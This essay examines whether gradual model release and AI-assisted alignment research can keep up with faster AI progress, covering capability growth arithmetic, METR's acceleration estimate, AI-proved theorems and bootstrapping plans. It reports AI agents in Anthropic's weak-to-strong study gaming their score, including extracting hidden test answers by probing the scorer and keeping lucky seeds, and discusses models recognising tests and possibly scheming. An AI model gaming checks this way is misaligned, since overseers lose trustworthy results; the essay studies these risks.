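In practice, the time developers take to learn from a failure varies widely. OpenAI began withdrawing the flattering version of GPT-4o after three days, well before its next flagship release. After the Hugging Face breach in July 2026, it added safeguards to Astra before releasing the model in early September, though Astra's results in the UK institute's simulations leave it unclear whether they worked. Anthropic took about seven months to find its January case of unauthorised access, and by then it had released Opus 4.6, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Dividing those releases into smaller ones would not have made anyone search the right records sooner.

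A developer can also delay a model's release until it has learned what it needs to. Zico Kolter, who chairs the Safety and Security Committee at OpenAI, has said that the committee formally asked for a delay twice, and that its requests for more data held up models on other occasions. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition critical of OpenAI's restructuring, finds this encouraging but notes that little is known about when and why the committee did so. Delays also have a commercial cost. When Astra came out, Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* remarked that OpenAI had fallen behind the "breakneck pace" of its rivals.

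## Whether gradual release can keep up with the acceleration the visions promise

Releases already come so close together that there is little time to learn from each one, and the visions of abundance promise much faster progress. In *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman imagines doing a decade's worth of research in a year, or in a month. He describes AI's current contribution to AI research as a "larval version of recursive self-improvement" and ends by hoping that people will scale "smoothly, exponentially and uneventfully through superintelligence".

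Even smooth exponential growth can be too fast for iterative deployment, because capability keeps rising while developers learn from a failure.

### How much capability grows in one learning cycle

If a measure of capability doubles every *D* months and a learning cycle takes *L* months, the measure grows by a factor of 2^(*L*/*D*) during one cycle.

About four months is a realistic value for *D*. The *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) from AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, gives doubling times of 4 and 4.5 months for the length of tasks that models complete successfully half the time. Lermen (2026), in *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*, reaches a similar figure for "effective compute", the amount of computing hardware multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that run on it. Hardware has been doubling every 7 months and efficiency roughly every 8. Because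 1/7 + 1/8 is about 1/3.7, their product doubles about every 3.7 months.

If *D* is 4 and *L* is 6, capability grows by a factor of 2^1.5, or about 2.8, in one cycle. If a developer starts studying a failure in a model that can do one-day tasks, its newest model will be able to do tasks of nearly three days by the time the study is finished. The table shows what happens when development speeds up. Its last column assumes that capability is measured by task length and that a working year has 250 days.

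| Pace of development | *D* (months) | *L* (months) | Growth in one cycle | A one-day task becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting pace | 4 | 6 | 2.8 times | about 3 days |
| Twice as fast, learning unchanged | 2 | 6 | 8 times | 8 days |
| Ten times as fast, learning unchanged | 0.4 | 6 | about 33,000 times | about 130 working years |
| Ten times as fast, half of the learning also ten times as fast | 0.4 | 3.3 | about 300 times | over a working year |
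| Ten times as fast, all of the learning also ten times as fast | 0.4 | 0.6 | 2.8 times | about 3 days |

A decade of research in a year is a tenfold speedup. If developers also learn from failures ten times faster, they are no worse off than before. But if half of the six-month cycle doesn't speed up, *L* falls only to 3.3 months (3 plus 0.3), and capability grows about 300-fold before developers finish learning from one failure.

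These numbers are illustrative. Six months is a round figure for *L*, a little less than Anthropic took to find its January case of unauthorised access, and some cycles are far shorter. This kind of growth also may not last. A decade of research in a month would be a 120-fold speedup, and with *L* still at six months the formula gives a number with 55 digits, so growth would hit some limit long before that. The formula also doesn't show how much a model's faults change as it becomes more capable. A model that handles tasks three times as long might fail in familiar ways or in new ones.

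The model is more useful for showing how much capability grows during a fixed delay at different rates of progress. With *D* at four months, capability goes through a quarter of a doubling in one month of waiting, which is about 19% growth. At ten times that pace, it goes through two and a half doublings in the same month and grows almost sixfold.

### Delays that more intelligence may not remove

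In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei points out that many scientific experiments have to be done in sequence, each building on the last. A major project, such as a cure for cancer, may therefore take an "irreducible minimum" of time that greater intelligence cannot shorten. He recommends asking of any task how much being smarter helps, and on what timescale. He applies the idea to biology and other fields that AI might transform, but it applies equally well to learning how to make AI safe.

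Some of that learning has to wait for real-world use. A popular chatbot can quickly reach a million conversations, so a fault that appears once in a million may show up soon after release. But it takes at least three months to find a fault that appears only after an AI has worked with the same team for that long. Developers can shorten the wait with simulated users and sped-up tasks, though models increasingly recognise simulations. Repairs also take time. OpenAI watched its long-running model for several weeks after restoring access, longer than the whole 0.6-month cycle in the table's last row.

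Human judgement is also slow. Lermen estimates that 10,000 AI agents, each producing about 1,000 tokens (short pieces of text) a second, would write roughly a trillion tokens a day. A thousand people reading full time could read about 100 million words a day, or about one part in 10,000. If the number of agents grew with the supply of computing hardware, that share would fall to about one in a million after four years. Most of the output wouldn't need reading, just as nobody reads every line a computer logs. But other AI systems would have to decide which parts people see, and Lermen warns that people tend to stop checking an automated process once its first results look right.

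Institutions add their own delays, such as the two months between METR's assessment of four AI companies and its publication of the results. Some of this delay is by choice, and a law could require faster publication. Boards, regulators and legislatures are harder to hurry when they have to understand an unfamiliar danger before acting on it.

Amodei also expects intelligence to find ways around many of its limits over time, even if some never disappear. The same could happen in safety research if, for example, an AI devised a test that revealed in an hour failures that now take months of use to find. Developers could learn how much of the cycle cannot be shortened by recording when each failure began, when somebody noticed it and when a repair passed its test. If the slow parts turned out to be mostly paperwork and waiting for staff, the gloomier rows of the table would be too pessimistic.

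### Evidence that AI is speeding up AI research

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* shows how quickly its researchers' work changed in 2026. Until June, the company's agents ran for less time in total than the researchers worked, but by mid-August they ran for about three workdays for each human workday. By August the median researcher, ranked by use of agents, used more than $600 of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges developers, and a researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. The company says it has met its goal of building an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

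These figures mostly measure effort, and effort may not turn into progress. OpenAI's researchers each ran more experiments in August than in any month since the company began counting in January 2025, but its supply of computing power had also grown significantly. OpenAI doubts that the overall pace of progress will keep up with such measures. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025, but the company thinks this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

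Over 11 weeks between August and October 2026, METR tried to measure the progress itself by examining Anthropic's internal data on models, computing power and staffing, and by interviewing about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. It guessed that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, although other factors probably mattered more in late 2025.

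The estimate is uncertain. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies. If those multiples applied to a starting pace of *D* = 4, capability would grow between 3 and 20 times in a six-month learning cycle. Developers would hardly notice the acceleration at the low end, but at the high end they would still be studying models that do a day's work when their newest ones did a month's. METR adds that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted was open to several plausible interpretations. Most of the evidence also concerns tasks with clear answers, so little of it may apply to messier research.

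Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for such a speedup, called "dramatic acceleration." According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the company reaches it when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic already has. She writes that a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds.

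The AI Futures Project drew a similar conclusion five days after METR published its estimate. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate that AI alone now makes progress 1.7 times as fast as it historically was. They forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows development by a substantial amount. By this they mean, roughly, that a company would rather rely entirely on automated researchers than on the best human team in the world working without AI. They reached this forecast partly by extending several trends:

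| Method | Predicted arrival of a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Straight-line growth in "research taste", or skill at judging what to try | July or September 2027 |
| Exponential growth in the productivity gains researchers report | Mid-2028 |
| The trend in how much of its research Anthropic has automated | Late 2027 |
| The trend in how much each gain in capability speeds up software research | July or December 2027 |
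| The group's existing model, using only runs that match a 1.7-fold speedup | February 2027 |

The agreement between these methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because some of them rely on the same METR estimate, which covers only one company. Researchers may also overstate their productivity gains. The earliest date moves later when Lifland and colleagues add the requirement that the model match a 1.2-fold speedup in May. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of that model had put the chance of a 1.7-fold speedup by November below 4%, and its makers have not settled why it was wrong. This large, recent error is a reason to trust the model less, but since the model predicted too little acceleration, the error is no reason to think gradual release can keep up.

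### Whether compute and experiments will slow self-improvement

People who expect gradual release to keep working can answer that AI research will hit limits. In Lermen's simplest model of automated research, the rate of improvement is proportional to current capability (d*C*/d*t* = *kC*), so capability grows exponentially, with a constant doubling time. The model assumes that AI can overcome slow experiments, limited data, hardware shortages and the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. Lermen acknowledges that other researchers think these obstacles could prevent explosive growth.

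Suppose we change the equation so that the rate of improvement is proportional to *C* to the power *a*. If *a* is 0.8, each doubling takes about 15% longer than the one before, so a developer who is falling behind will eventually catch up. If *a* is 1.2, each doubling takes about 13% less time than the one before, and even a fairly quick learning cycle becomes too slow. Most arguments about bottlenecks are in effect about whether *a* is above or below 1.

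Tom Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides this feedback loop into three stages. More capable AI supplies more research labour, more labour increases total research effort, and more effort produces more capable AI. He thinks METR's findings considerably strengthen the case for the first stage, because a modest rise in capability seems to have produced much more useful labour than he expected. He thinks they strengthen the case for the third a little, because progress has sped up more than people might have predicted from the extra effort.

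Computing power matters most in the second stage. A thousand extra researchers are of limited use if they all have to wait for the same machines. Anthropic's progress roughly doubled without faster growth in training compute, which counts against the view that extra labour barely helps unless compute growth accelerates too. But Davidson finds it more plausible that compute limits the speedup only once progress is several times as fast as today, and METR's evidence does not test this milder view. Some new algorithms may also work only at larger scales, so researchers could not discover them without larger training runs. Davidson concludes that an intelligence explosion, in which AI progress keeps accelerating until it produces superintelligence, is "far from inevitable".

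METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, but it was not confident. Anthropic redacted its analysis of several bottlenecks. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more of its researchers' time and become the main limits on progress. It also expects compute to matter more as other limits weaken. Pachocki likewise observes that significant improvements in algorithms tend to go with access to more compute. Yet he has a "strong expectation", based on OpenAI's internal results, that the present speed of progress could continue into recursive self-improvement. He has better information than outsiders, but they cannot check it.

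A bottleneck has to be severe to make gradual release safe. If compute limited AI research to three times its starting pace, capability would still grow about 23-fold during a six-month learning cycle. It would grow about 8-fold if developers could also do half of the cycle's work three times as fast. A tighter limit would help more, but it would also rule out Altman's decade of research in a year. Anyone who relies on bottlenecks to keep AI development slow enough to learn from has to give up part of the acceleration that made the vision attractive.

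### Whether AI can speed up learning as well

A more hopeful reply is that AI will also make learning faster, as it already does in some cases. Claude helped Anthropic review millions of test records for signs of unauthorised access, which would have taken a human team years. OpenAI's agents fix faults in the company's research systems well enough that one team has stopped holding help sessions for colleagues. Similar agents could reproduce a model's failures, look for their causes and test hundreds of repairs overnight.

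To keep growth per cycle at 2.8 times during a tenfold speedup, AI would have to shorten the whole cycle from six months to about 18 days. Even if AI finished every other step instantly, a single month of human review or real-world use would allow almost sixfold growth per cycle.

The quality of a repair matters as much as its speed. A developer that accepts a bad repair after 18 days hasn't really shortened the cycle, because the failure remains and the developer now believes it is fixed. The AI that explains and repairs failures must therefore be good at alignment research, and the developer must have grounds to trust its results. Lermen argues that automation will favour capability research, where progress is easier to score. If that is right, capability growth will speed up more than repairs will.

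Lehane writes that OpenAI wants to use each generation of AI to help make the next one safer and easier to control. This is AI-assisted alignment research, so when AI advances quickly, the argument for gradual release depends on the visions' other main assumption, that such research will work. A reader who counts the two strategies as separate safeguards will therefore overestimate the protection they give together. Suppose, for illustration, that each has a 60% chance of being enough to keep AI aligned. If they were independent, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 84%. But if gradual release can keep up only when AI-assisted research works, that chance is still 60%.

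### What holding back does to the promised schedule

Developers can also choose to go slower than their tools allow. In this model, a developer controls *D*, at least for its own systems, and could keep growth per cycle at 2.8 times by delaying more capable models until it had learned enough from the current ones. OpenAI accepts this in principle. Lehane says that if the company cannot meet safety standards without slowing capability growth, the standards should come first, and Pachocki wants to slow development while strengthening alignment and monitoring.

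This reply would make gradual release workable, but progress would be slower than the visions promise. If AI could make half of a six-month cycle ten times faster, *L* would be 3.3 months, and *D* would have to be at least 2.2 months to keep growth from exceeding 2.8 times per cycle. Development could then go about 1.8 times as fast, so a decade of progress in AI would take around five and a half years instead of one. If the other three months were fixed, developers could never go more than twice as fast, however much AI sped up the rest of the cycle. A vision that promises both the tenfold speedup and careful learning at every step therefore needs nearly all of the learning to speed up too.

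Slowing one model does not necessarily slow a company's overall research. On 7 August, OpenAI restricted where its staff could run Astra because of early evidence that the model might have critical cyber capabilities. In the following week, the computing power allocated to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%. But the allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of that drop, so the total hardly changed. The restriction may still have held back OpenAI's most capable system, which matters most for safety. However, researchers can use what they learn on other models to build Astra's successor faster once the restriction ends.

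A developer's wish to slow down does not immediately change its rate of progress. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, point out that METR was still studying Anthropic's doubled pace when Amodei published his September essay calling for slower capability growth. METR's data covered a period that began well before the essay, and Anthropic later delayed the first stage of training its next model by six weeks, so the doubled pace is not good evidence that Amodei was insincere. But the delay is small compared with the doubling, because six weeks of work at the new pace would bring Anthropic back to where the old pace would have put it.

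## Whether alignment is one more scientific problem that AI can solve

Readers of the abundance visions may reason that AI will soon solve hard problems across science, that alignment is a hard scientific problem, and that AI will therefore solve alignment. Altman and Pachocki come close to this argument, but they claim only that AI's help is necessary for solving alignment.

If "hard problems across science" means all of them, then an AI that can solve them can also solve alignment, but nobody has evidence for so strong a premise. If it means many of them, alignment could be an exception, so the argument depends on how closely alignment resembles the problems AI has already solved.

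### The evidence from mathematics

In October 2026 OpenAI announced in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* that its models had proved the local smoothing conjecture. Christopher Sogge proposed the conjecture in 1991, and it implies that waves cannot stay sharply focused for long. Mathematicians had proved the two-dimensional case in 2019. The models proved it in every dimension, which also settled two other famous problems, according to InternetUA's *Зламав гіпотезу 1991 року* (2026). They finished the proof on 18 October, and a day later there was a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

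On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open question about prime numbers. He had worked on it with Claude for months. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, and *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Two weeks later OpenAI published a counterexample to the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. The counterexample is a space with the topology of a four-dimensional sphere but a different smooth structure. Lean accepted that proof too (GeekRadar, *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?*, 2026).

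These results make difficulty alone a poor reason to think that alignment is beyond AI. The models have also shown ingenuity. Noga Alon, a mathematician quoted by OpenAI, found the answer to the Erdős unit distance problem surprising and called the proof's use of algebraic number theory "elegant and clever". Alignment may need a similar idea from a field that few alignment researchers know.

Much alignment work is also ordinary experiment and engineering. Researchers write code, design tests, train small models with deliberate faults and try to break safeguards. In some ways their experiments are easier than those in biology. Amodei complains that biological data seldom isolate one effect from thousands of others, but an alignment researcher can copy a model exactly, run it a thousand times, read every number inside it and change one thing at a time. He also argues that people could often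 have made great discoveries years earlier. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realize they could use it to edit genes. If alignment is missing a similar idea, millions of capable AIs working as researchers might find it quickly.

The evidence is thinner outside mathematics. The October announcement included a physics result, but it was also mathematical. It concerned whether quantum chromodynamics, the theory of the force that binds atomic nuclei, exists as a well-defined theory. In biology, thousands of OpenAI's agents analysed data from millions of mouse brain cells in 32 minutes. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches Science Blog to Showcase AI-Driven Discoveries* (2026) reports that the agents found possible mechanisms, which scientists still have to test.

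Even in mathematics, AI can solve many hard problems without being able to solve a given one chosen in advance. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave a model about 4,000 open problems and published results on 372 of them, or roughly 9%. By OpenAI's count, the model fully solved 63% of those 372. That proportion may rise fast, since the October results included a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis and the full proof came about six weeks later. But the abundance visions need a solution to alignment in particular, whereas mathematicians can celebrate whichever problems get solved.

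### Crisp and fuzzy tasks

Mathematical proofs are also unusually easy to check. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) uses alignment researcher Jan Leike's distinction between crisp and fuzzy tasks. Crisp tasks have clear criteria for success and answers on which experts reliably agree, while fuzzy tasks lack such criteria and reasonable experts may disagree about them. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to judge. For example, anybody can see whether a photograph shows a bus, even if they can't define a bus. The troublesome fuzzy tasks are those that people systematically misjudge.

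Checking a Lean proof is about as clear-cut as research gets. For the Riemann hypothesis, dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code, two independent tools confirmed that it proved the right theorem, and several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted it. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the result within about a day, and nobody had to trust Claude or understand the proof. People mainly had to judge whether the formal statement matched what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. Experts had already vetted that statement, which was in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics.

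A drug trial falls in the middle. Researchers randomly assign patients to the drug or a comparison treatment, and they can count the heart attacks in each group. But they have to judge whether the patients resemble the people who will later take the drug, and whether a harm might take ten years to appear. Experts disagree about these judgments, and what happens to later patients often shows who was right.

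A verdict that a very capable model is not scheming belongs near the fuzzy end. Researchers have no outcome to count, such as heart attacks. They can collect honesty tests, signals from inside the model and experiments on weaker models, but they still have to judge how strong each result is as evidence about the model in question and how to combine them. A computer can't check the verdict the way it checks a proof, because nobody has written a formal statement of "this model is not scheming" that experts accept.

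This matters because a reliable checker makes even a low success rate useful. Suppose an AI proposes 100 solutions to an alignment problem and nine work. A perfect checker would identify all nine. Human judges who accept 90% of the good proposals and 30% of the bad ones would approve about 35, and more than three-quarters of those would be wrong. A more capable AI would propose more solutions that work, but the judges would also need to get better at rejecting the rest, especially if the AI's mistakes became more convincing.

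Mathematicians can also accept a proof before they understand it, if Lean has checked it. OpenAI describes its October manuscripts as "a form of raw research data", and Yuen, in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, complains that a Lean proof of one of the company's results gives him no understanding. Others have been working backwards from the AI's proofs to simpler ones. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that Kevin Barreto, an undergraduate at Cambridge, shortened the proof of one landmark result in number theory to three pages. But when people have to judge a safety argument themselves, understanding it is part of the check, so 250,000 pages of AI-written reasoning about why a model is safe would be of little use until somebody had understood them.

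The optimist can reply that skill at crisp tasks may carry over to fuzzy ones. On the day Alpöge released his proof, another mathematician posted a human-written, 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis. According to Torres, readers using AI reported problems in it within hours. AI critics could likewise find mistakes in arguments about safety, and people could often confirm a mistake once it was pointed out. But if the critics found no mistake, that would be weaker evidence that the argument was sound. Models have also become good at writing, which is fuzzy, but Bowkis and colleagues note that people can judge writing well enough to train models on it. That success does not show that the same training would work where people unknowingly reward wrong answers.

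### Four possible differences from other sciences

Researchers cannot safely test whether a model capable of serious harm is aligned by giving it a real opportunity to cause that harm. Developers can observe misbehaviour in weaker models because they can survive the consequences.

Scientists in other fields can study things they cannot observe directly. Geologists have never seen the Earth's core, but they can infer its structure from the way earthquake waves pass through it, because they have a well-tested theory of how waves travel through rock. Alignment researchers have no comparable theory of generalisation, as Pachocki acknowledges. This difference could shrink if AI helped to develop one.

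Models can also recognise tests, and the results for Mythos 5.2 suggest that this already affects current systems. It matters mainly for research that relies on how a model behaves. Medicine has a similar problem, because patients who know they are getting a new drug may report feeling better, so researchers don't tell patients which treatment they have received. But a patient who guesses correctly still can't shrink a tumour at will, whereas a model that recognises a test can change the behaviour that researchers want to measure.

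Tests will become harder to disguise as models get better than people at noticing clues. An AI that designs tests could also reveal them by accident. Bowkis and colleagues imagine a research agent naming a file "scheming_test.py" where the model under test could read it. Altering the model's internals to change its belief about whether it is being tested, as Anthropic has done, is more promising than improving the disguise.

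An error about alignment may be impossible to correct. Scientists are often wrong, sometimes for decades. Many nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travelled through a medium called the aether, until the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905 led them to abandon the idea. The mistake harmed nobody, so physicists had time to correct it. But if a powerful model were wrongly judged safe, a company could release it before anyone found the error.

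This difference, too, applies only to systems that people might be unable to stop. Most mistakes in today's alignment research are recoverable, and engineers have sometimes succeeded without a second chance. The James Webb Space Telescope, for example, unfolded correctly in space, too far away for anyone to repair it. But its engineers had tested its parts on the ground and knew a lot about how materials behave in cold and vacuum. They also didn't have to consider whether the telescope would behave differently because it was being tested, as an AI system might.

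The fourth difference is that an AI used to study alignment may itself be misaligned. A biologist's microscope can be defective, but it has no aims that a false result would serve. If developers can't tell whether a model is aligned, they can't be sure that a similar model is doing alignment research honestly. This applies to all alignment work that AI does, even on weak models, but it matters only to the extent that people have to trust the AI about the result. People could check a proof such as Alpöge's even if a scheming model had written it.

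For fuzzy work, developers could start with a weaker AI that they understand better and move to stronger ones in small steps. The plan that Bowkis and colleagues examine requires the first AI researcher not to be scheming, because it helps supply the evidence about its successor. But the weaker AI might be trustworthy and still unable to do the hardest part of the work, such as developing the missing theory of generalisation.

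### Where more intelligence would help

Amodei listed limits on intelligence with fields such as biology in mind, but his list also suggests where more capable researchers would speed up alignment. One of those limits, the speed of the outside world, should slow alignment research less than it slows medicine. Human trials often take years, and studies of long-term outcomes can take decades, whereas most alignment experiments run on computers. The main exceptions are tests for faults that appear only after long use.

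A lack of data is a harder limit. Amodei gives the example of particle physics, where researchers have many ingenious theories but too little data to choose between them. He suggests that superintelligence might not do much better without a bigger accelerator. Alignment researchers have plenty of data on current models but none on systems more capable than people. To get that data, somebody would have to build such a system, which would create the danger that the research is meant to prevent.

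More intelligence also helps little with some kinds of complexity. Amodei thinks that even a very powerful AI could predict a chaotic system, such as three bodies moving under each other's gravity, only slightly further ahead than people can now. If predicting everything a model will do is like that, more intelligence won't make it possible, but alignment may not require it. An engineer can be confident that a bridge will stand without predicting every gust of wind, and researchers might be able to show that a model stays within certain bounds without predicting each of its actions. Nobody yet knows whether such bounds exist for the behaviour that matters most.

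Amodei's human constraints need more care. He thinks that bureaucracy adds unnecessary time to clinical trials and hopes that AI will help to improve the system. An AI that sped up alignment research might similarly remove pointless paperwork. But some of the delay comes from people checking the AI's work, and removing that would also remove their protection against a mistaken or dishonest AI. The delay is worth keeping until people have a faster check that is at least as reliable. (Physical laws, the last item on Amodei's list, probably matter little here.)

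More intelligence might also make it possible to get around some of these limits. In one of Amodei's examples from biology, an experiment on cells replaces one on live animals. The closest equivalent in alignment would be a theory of generalisation, because it would let researchers learn about stronger models from weaker ones. Such a theory might help alignment research more than a thousand extra experiments of the present kind, since it would ease the shortage of data and reduce the need for dangerous observations.

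### Solving alignment before people need the solution

None of these limits shows that alignment is unsolvable. AI and people might well solve it given centuries, but the benefits in these visions are supposed to arrive within a decade or so. Bernhard Riemann stated his hypothesis in 1859, and the long wait for a proof harmed nobody. Alignment has a deadline, because the AI progress that might help solve it also brings closer the systems that need to be aligned.

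Whether the solution comes in time depends on three things: when AI becomes able to solve alignment, how long the work then takes, and when somebody first builds a system that people might be unable to stop. Suppose AI could begin useful work on the hardest problems in January 2028 and needed 18 months, finishing in July 2029. If somebody first built such a system in January 2029, the solution would come six months too late, even though AI was able to find it.

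The mathematical results are a reason to expect the first of these dates sooner, since few people foresaw how quickly AI would reach the Riemann hypothesis. But Pachocki says that current training most quickly improves the abilities that are easiest to measure, and mathematics is one of them. OpenAI gives automated alignment research priority over mathematics, yet its models have proved hundreds of theorems. The comparison isn't entirely fair because OpenAI's automated researcher is unfinished, but it suggests that a model can become brilliant at mathematics well before it can solve alignment.

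The dates could also be linked. If only a system more capable than the best human researchers can solve alignment, that system may also be the first one people can't reliably control, and developers would need the solution before they could trust the system that was supposed to find it. If a weaker system is enough, developers could stop increasing capability when they reach it and give it the 18 months to work on alignment. AI's success in other sciences doesn't establish which of these is true.

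## Using AI systems to do alignment research: the plan and the experiments

Developers who plan to use AI for alignment research are counting on a fairly weak system being enough. In *Alignment MVP*, Jan Leike (2022) proposed a "minimal viable product" for alignment, a system aligned and capable enough to speed up research on aligning its more capable successors. Leike, who worked on alignment at OpenAI at the time, argued that such a system need not be smarter than the best human experts, because it could work much faster and try many more ideas at once.

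### From tools to automated researchers

At the lowest level of AI-assisted alignment research, people decide what to study and use a model as a tool to write code, label parts of another model's internals or pick suspicious passages out of thousands of transcripts. In an early example from OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022), a model that criticised summaries helped people find 50% more flaws in them. At the next level, an agent carries out a well-defined piece of a project, as OpenAI's "research intern" does.

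An automated alignment researcher proposes ideas, designs and runs experiments, interprets the results and decides what to try next, while people set the goal and the measure of success. Anthropic's two experiments in 2026 had this level of automation.

Later, agents might also choose the problems, invent the measures and assemble the evidence about whether the next model is safe. Bowkis and colleagues compare people at that stage to a funding body judging the results of its grants. At the last level, "hand-off", people no longer contribute meaningfully to the safety or quality of the research. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith points out that AI could match the best experts at every part of the work without hand-off, because people could still review the results and step in when they saw a problem.

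### OpenAI's plans from 2022 to 2028

OpenAI adopted Leike's idea in August 2022. It wanted AI to eventually do almost all of the intellectual work of alignment research, with people mainly reviewing it. OpenAI thought this was feasible because checking alignment research is "substantially easier than producing it", especially with AI assistance, and because the systems would need human-level ability only in the relevant fields. But it acknowledged that the plan could fail if the least capable model that could help was already too dangerous when badly aligned, in which case OpenAI would get little help from its own systems.

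The following July, OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a team to build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher" and then use vast computing power to scale up its work. Leike led the team with Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist. They planned to develop a training method for tasks that people find hard to judge, and to search the resulting model for bad behaviour and suspicious internal computations. They would also deliberately train some misaligned models to test whether their checks caught the worst cases. OpenAI gave the team four years and 20% of the computing power it had secured by then. It disbanded the team in May 2024, after both leaders resigned.

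OpenAI kept the idea of an automated researcher but broadened the work it would do. In October 2025 Altman set March 2028 as the target for a "true automated AI researcher", according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push*. In June 2026 Altman and Pachocki published a more cautious plan, writing that by March 2028 OpenAI "may have" a significant fraction of its research done by AI systems working with its own researchers. By September OpenAI was again writing about creating an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and it reported strong progress.

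The automated researcher that OpenAI planned in 2023 was meant for alignment, whereas the one it plans now is meant to advance both deep learning and alignment. Neither of the 2026 texts reserves a share of the researcher's work, or of OpenAI's computing power, for alignment. The schedule has also slipped. OpenAI had hoped to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence by July 2027, and it now hopes that by March 2028 it will have the researcher that would help solve them.

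### Using each model to align the next

A human-level researcher might be unable to align a superintelligence directly, so the usual plan divides the task into steps. Bowkis and colleagues describe a version of this plan, often called bootstrapping, in order to examine how it could fail:

1. People establish that a first agent, Agent 0, is not scheming, and put copies of it to work on alignment research.
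2. The copies and human researchers develop ways to align Agent 1, which is somewhat more capable.
3. They combine their evidence into an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that Agent 1 is not scheming.
4. If the estimate is good enough, the developer deploys Agent 1, which joins the research on Agent 2.
5. The process repeats with each new agent, and people hand over more of the work each time.

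The plan depends on the first agent, Agent 0, being trustworthy. People have to check it largely with their own methods, since no earlier agent in the series can help them.

The gaps between agents also have to be small enough for each agent to handle the research its successor requires. But smaller gaps mean more steps, and every step has to succeed. If there are ten independent steps, each with a 95% chance of success, the whole series succeeds about 60% of the time. A developer that divided the same progress into 40 steps would need each to succeed 98.7% of the time to match that. Smaller gaps therefore help only if they make each step much more reliable.

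Finally, people have to be able to check the work. Carlsmith distinguishes research that tries to raise a measured score, ordinary science that experiments or proofs can test, and conceptual research that people can judge only by thinking it through. He is fairly optimistic about automating the first two kinds, which people can test, and suggests using the results to build better ways of checking conceptual research. An overall safety assessment draws on all three, so it includes fuzzy judgements. A convincing but mistaken assessment would be more dangerous than a failure to find any way to align the agents' successor, because the developer would recognise that failure and know it had to stop.

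### Training a strong model with a weak teacher

Anthropic published the first of its two studies, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, in April 2026. Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine agents a problem that resembles people supervising AI smarter than themselves. A small language model labels examples for a larger one to learn from. Many of the labels are wrong, and the agents have to find a training method that makes the larger model perform as well as if the labels had been correct. Leike, by then at Anthropic, co-wrote the study.

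The score is the share of the performance gap that the student recovers. Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time, and the student would be right 80% of the time if it learned from correct labels. If the student reaches 75% after learning from the teacher's labels, it has recovered three-quarters of the gap and scores 0.75.

In the main task, the models predicted which of two chatbot replies people would prefer. The student had about eight times as many parameters as the teacher. Two researchers on the study spent seven days adjusting four published methods and reached a score of 0.23. The agents, all running on Claude Opus 4.6, reached 0.97 within five days. They worked a total of 800 hours, which cost about $18,000, or $22 an hour.

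The conditions of the comparison somewhat favoured the agents. They could invent methods, whereas the people were tuning existing ones, and the agents' 800 hours were about seven times what two people work in seven eight-hour days. But hiring people for another 700 hours would cost far more than the agents did and take much longer unless the team was large.

Some of the agents' methods were simple. One, which scored 0.68, trained the student first on the half of the examples that the teacher was most confident about, then on all of them in smaller steps. Wen and colleagues say that understanding and checking the agents' methods took them far less time than inventing such methods would have. This supports OpenAI's 2022 claim that checking is easier than producing, at least when people can still follow the methods and the problem has a numerical score.

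The agents also found ways to raise the score without solving the problem. On a set of mathematics questions, one noticed that the most common answer was usually correct, so it ignored the teacher and told the student to choose that answer. On a coding task that required the student to predict whether a program was correct, an agent ran the programs instead. Agents repeated training with different random starting values and kept the luckiest result. They also extracted hidden test answers from the scoring system by changing one prediction at a time and watching the score.

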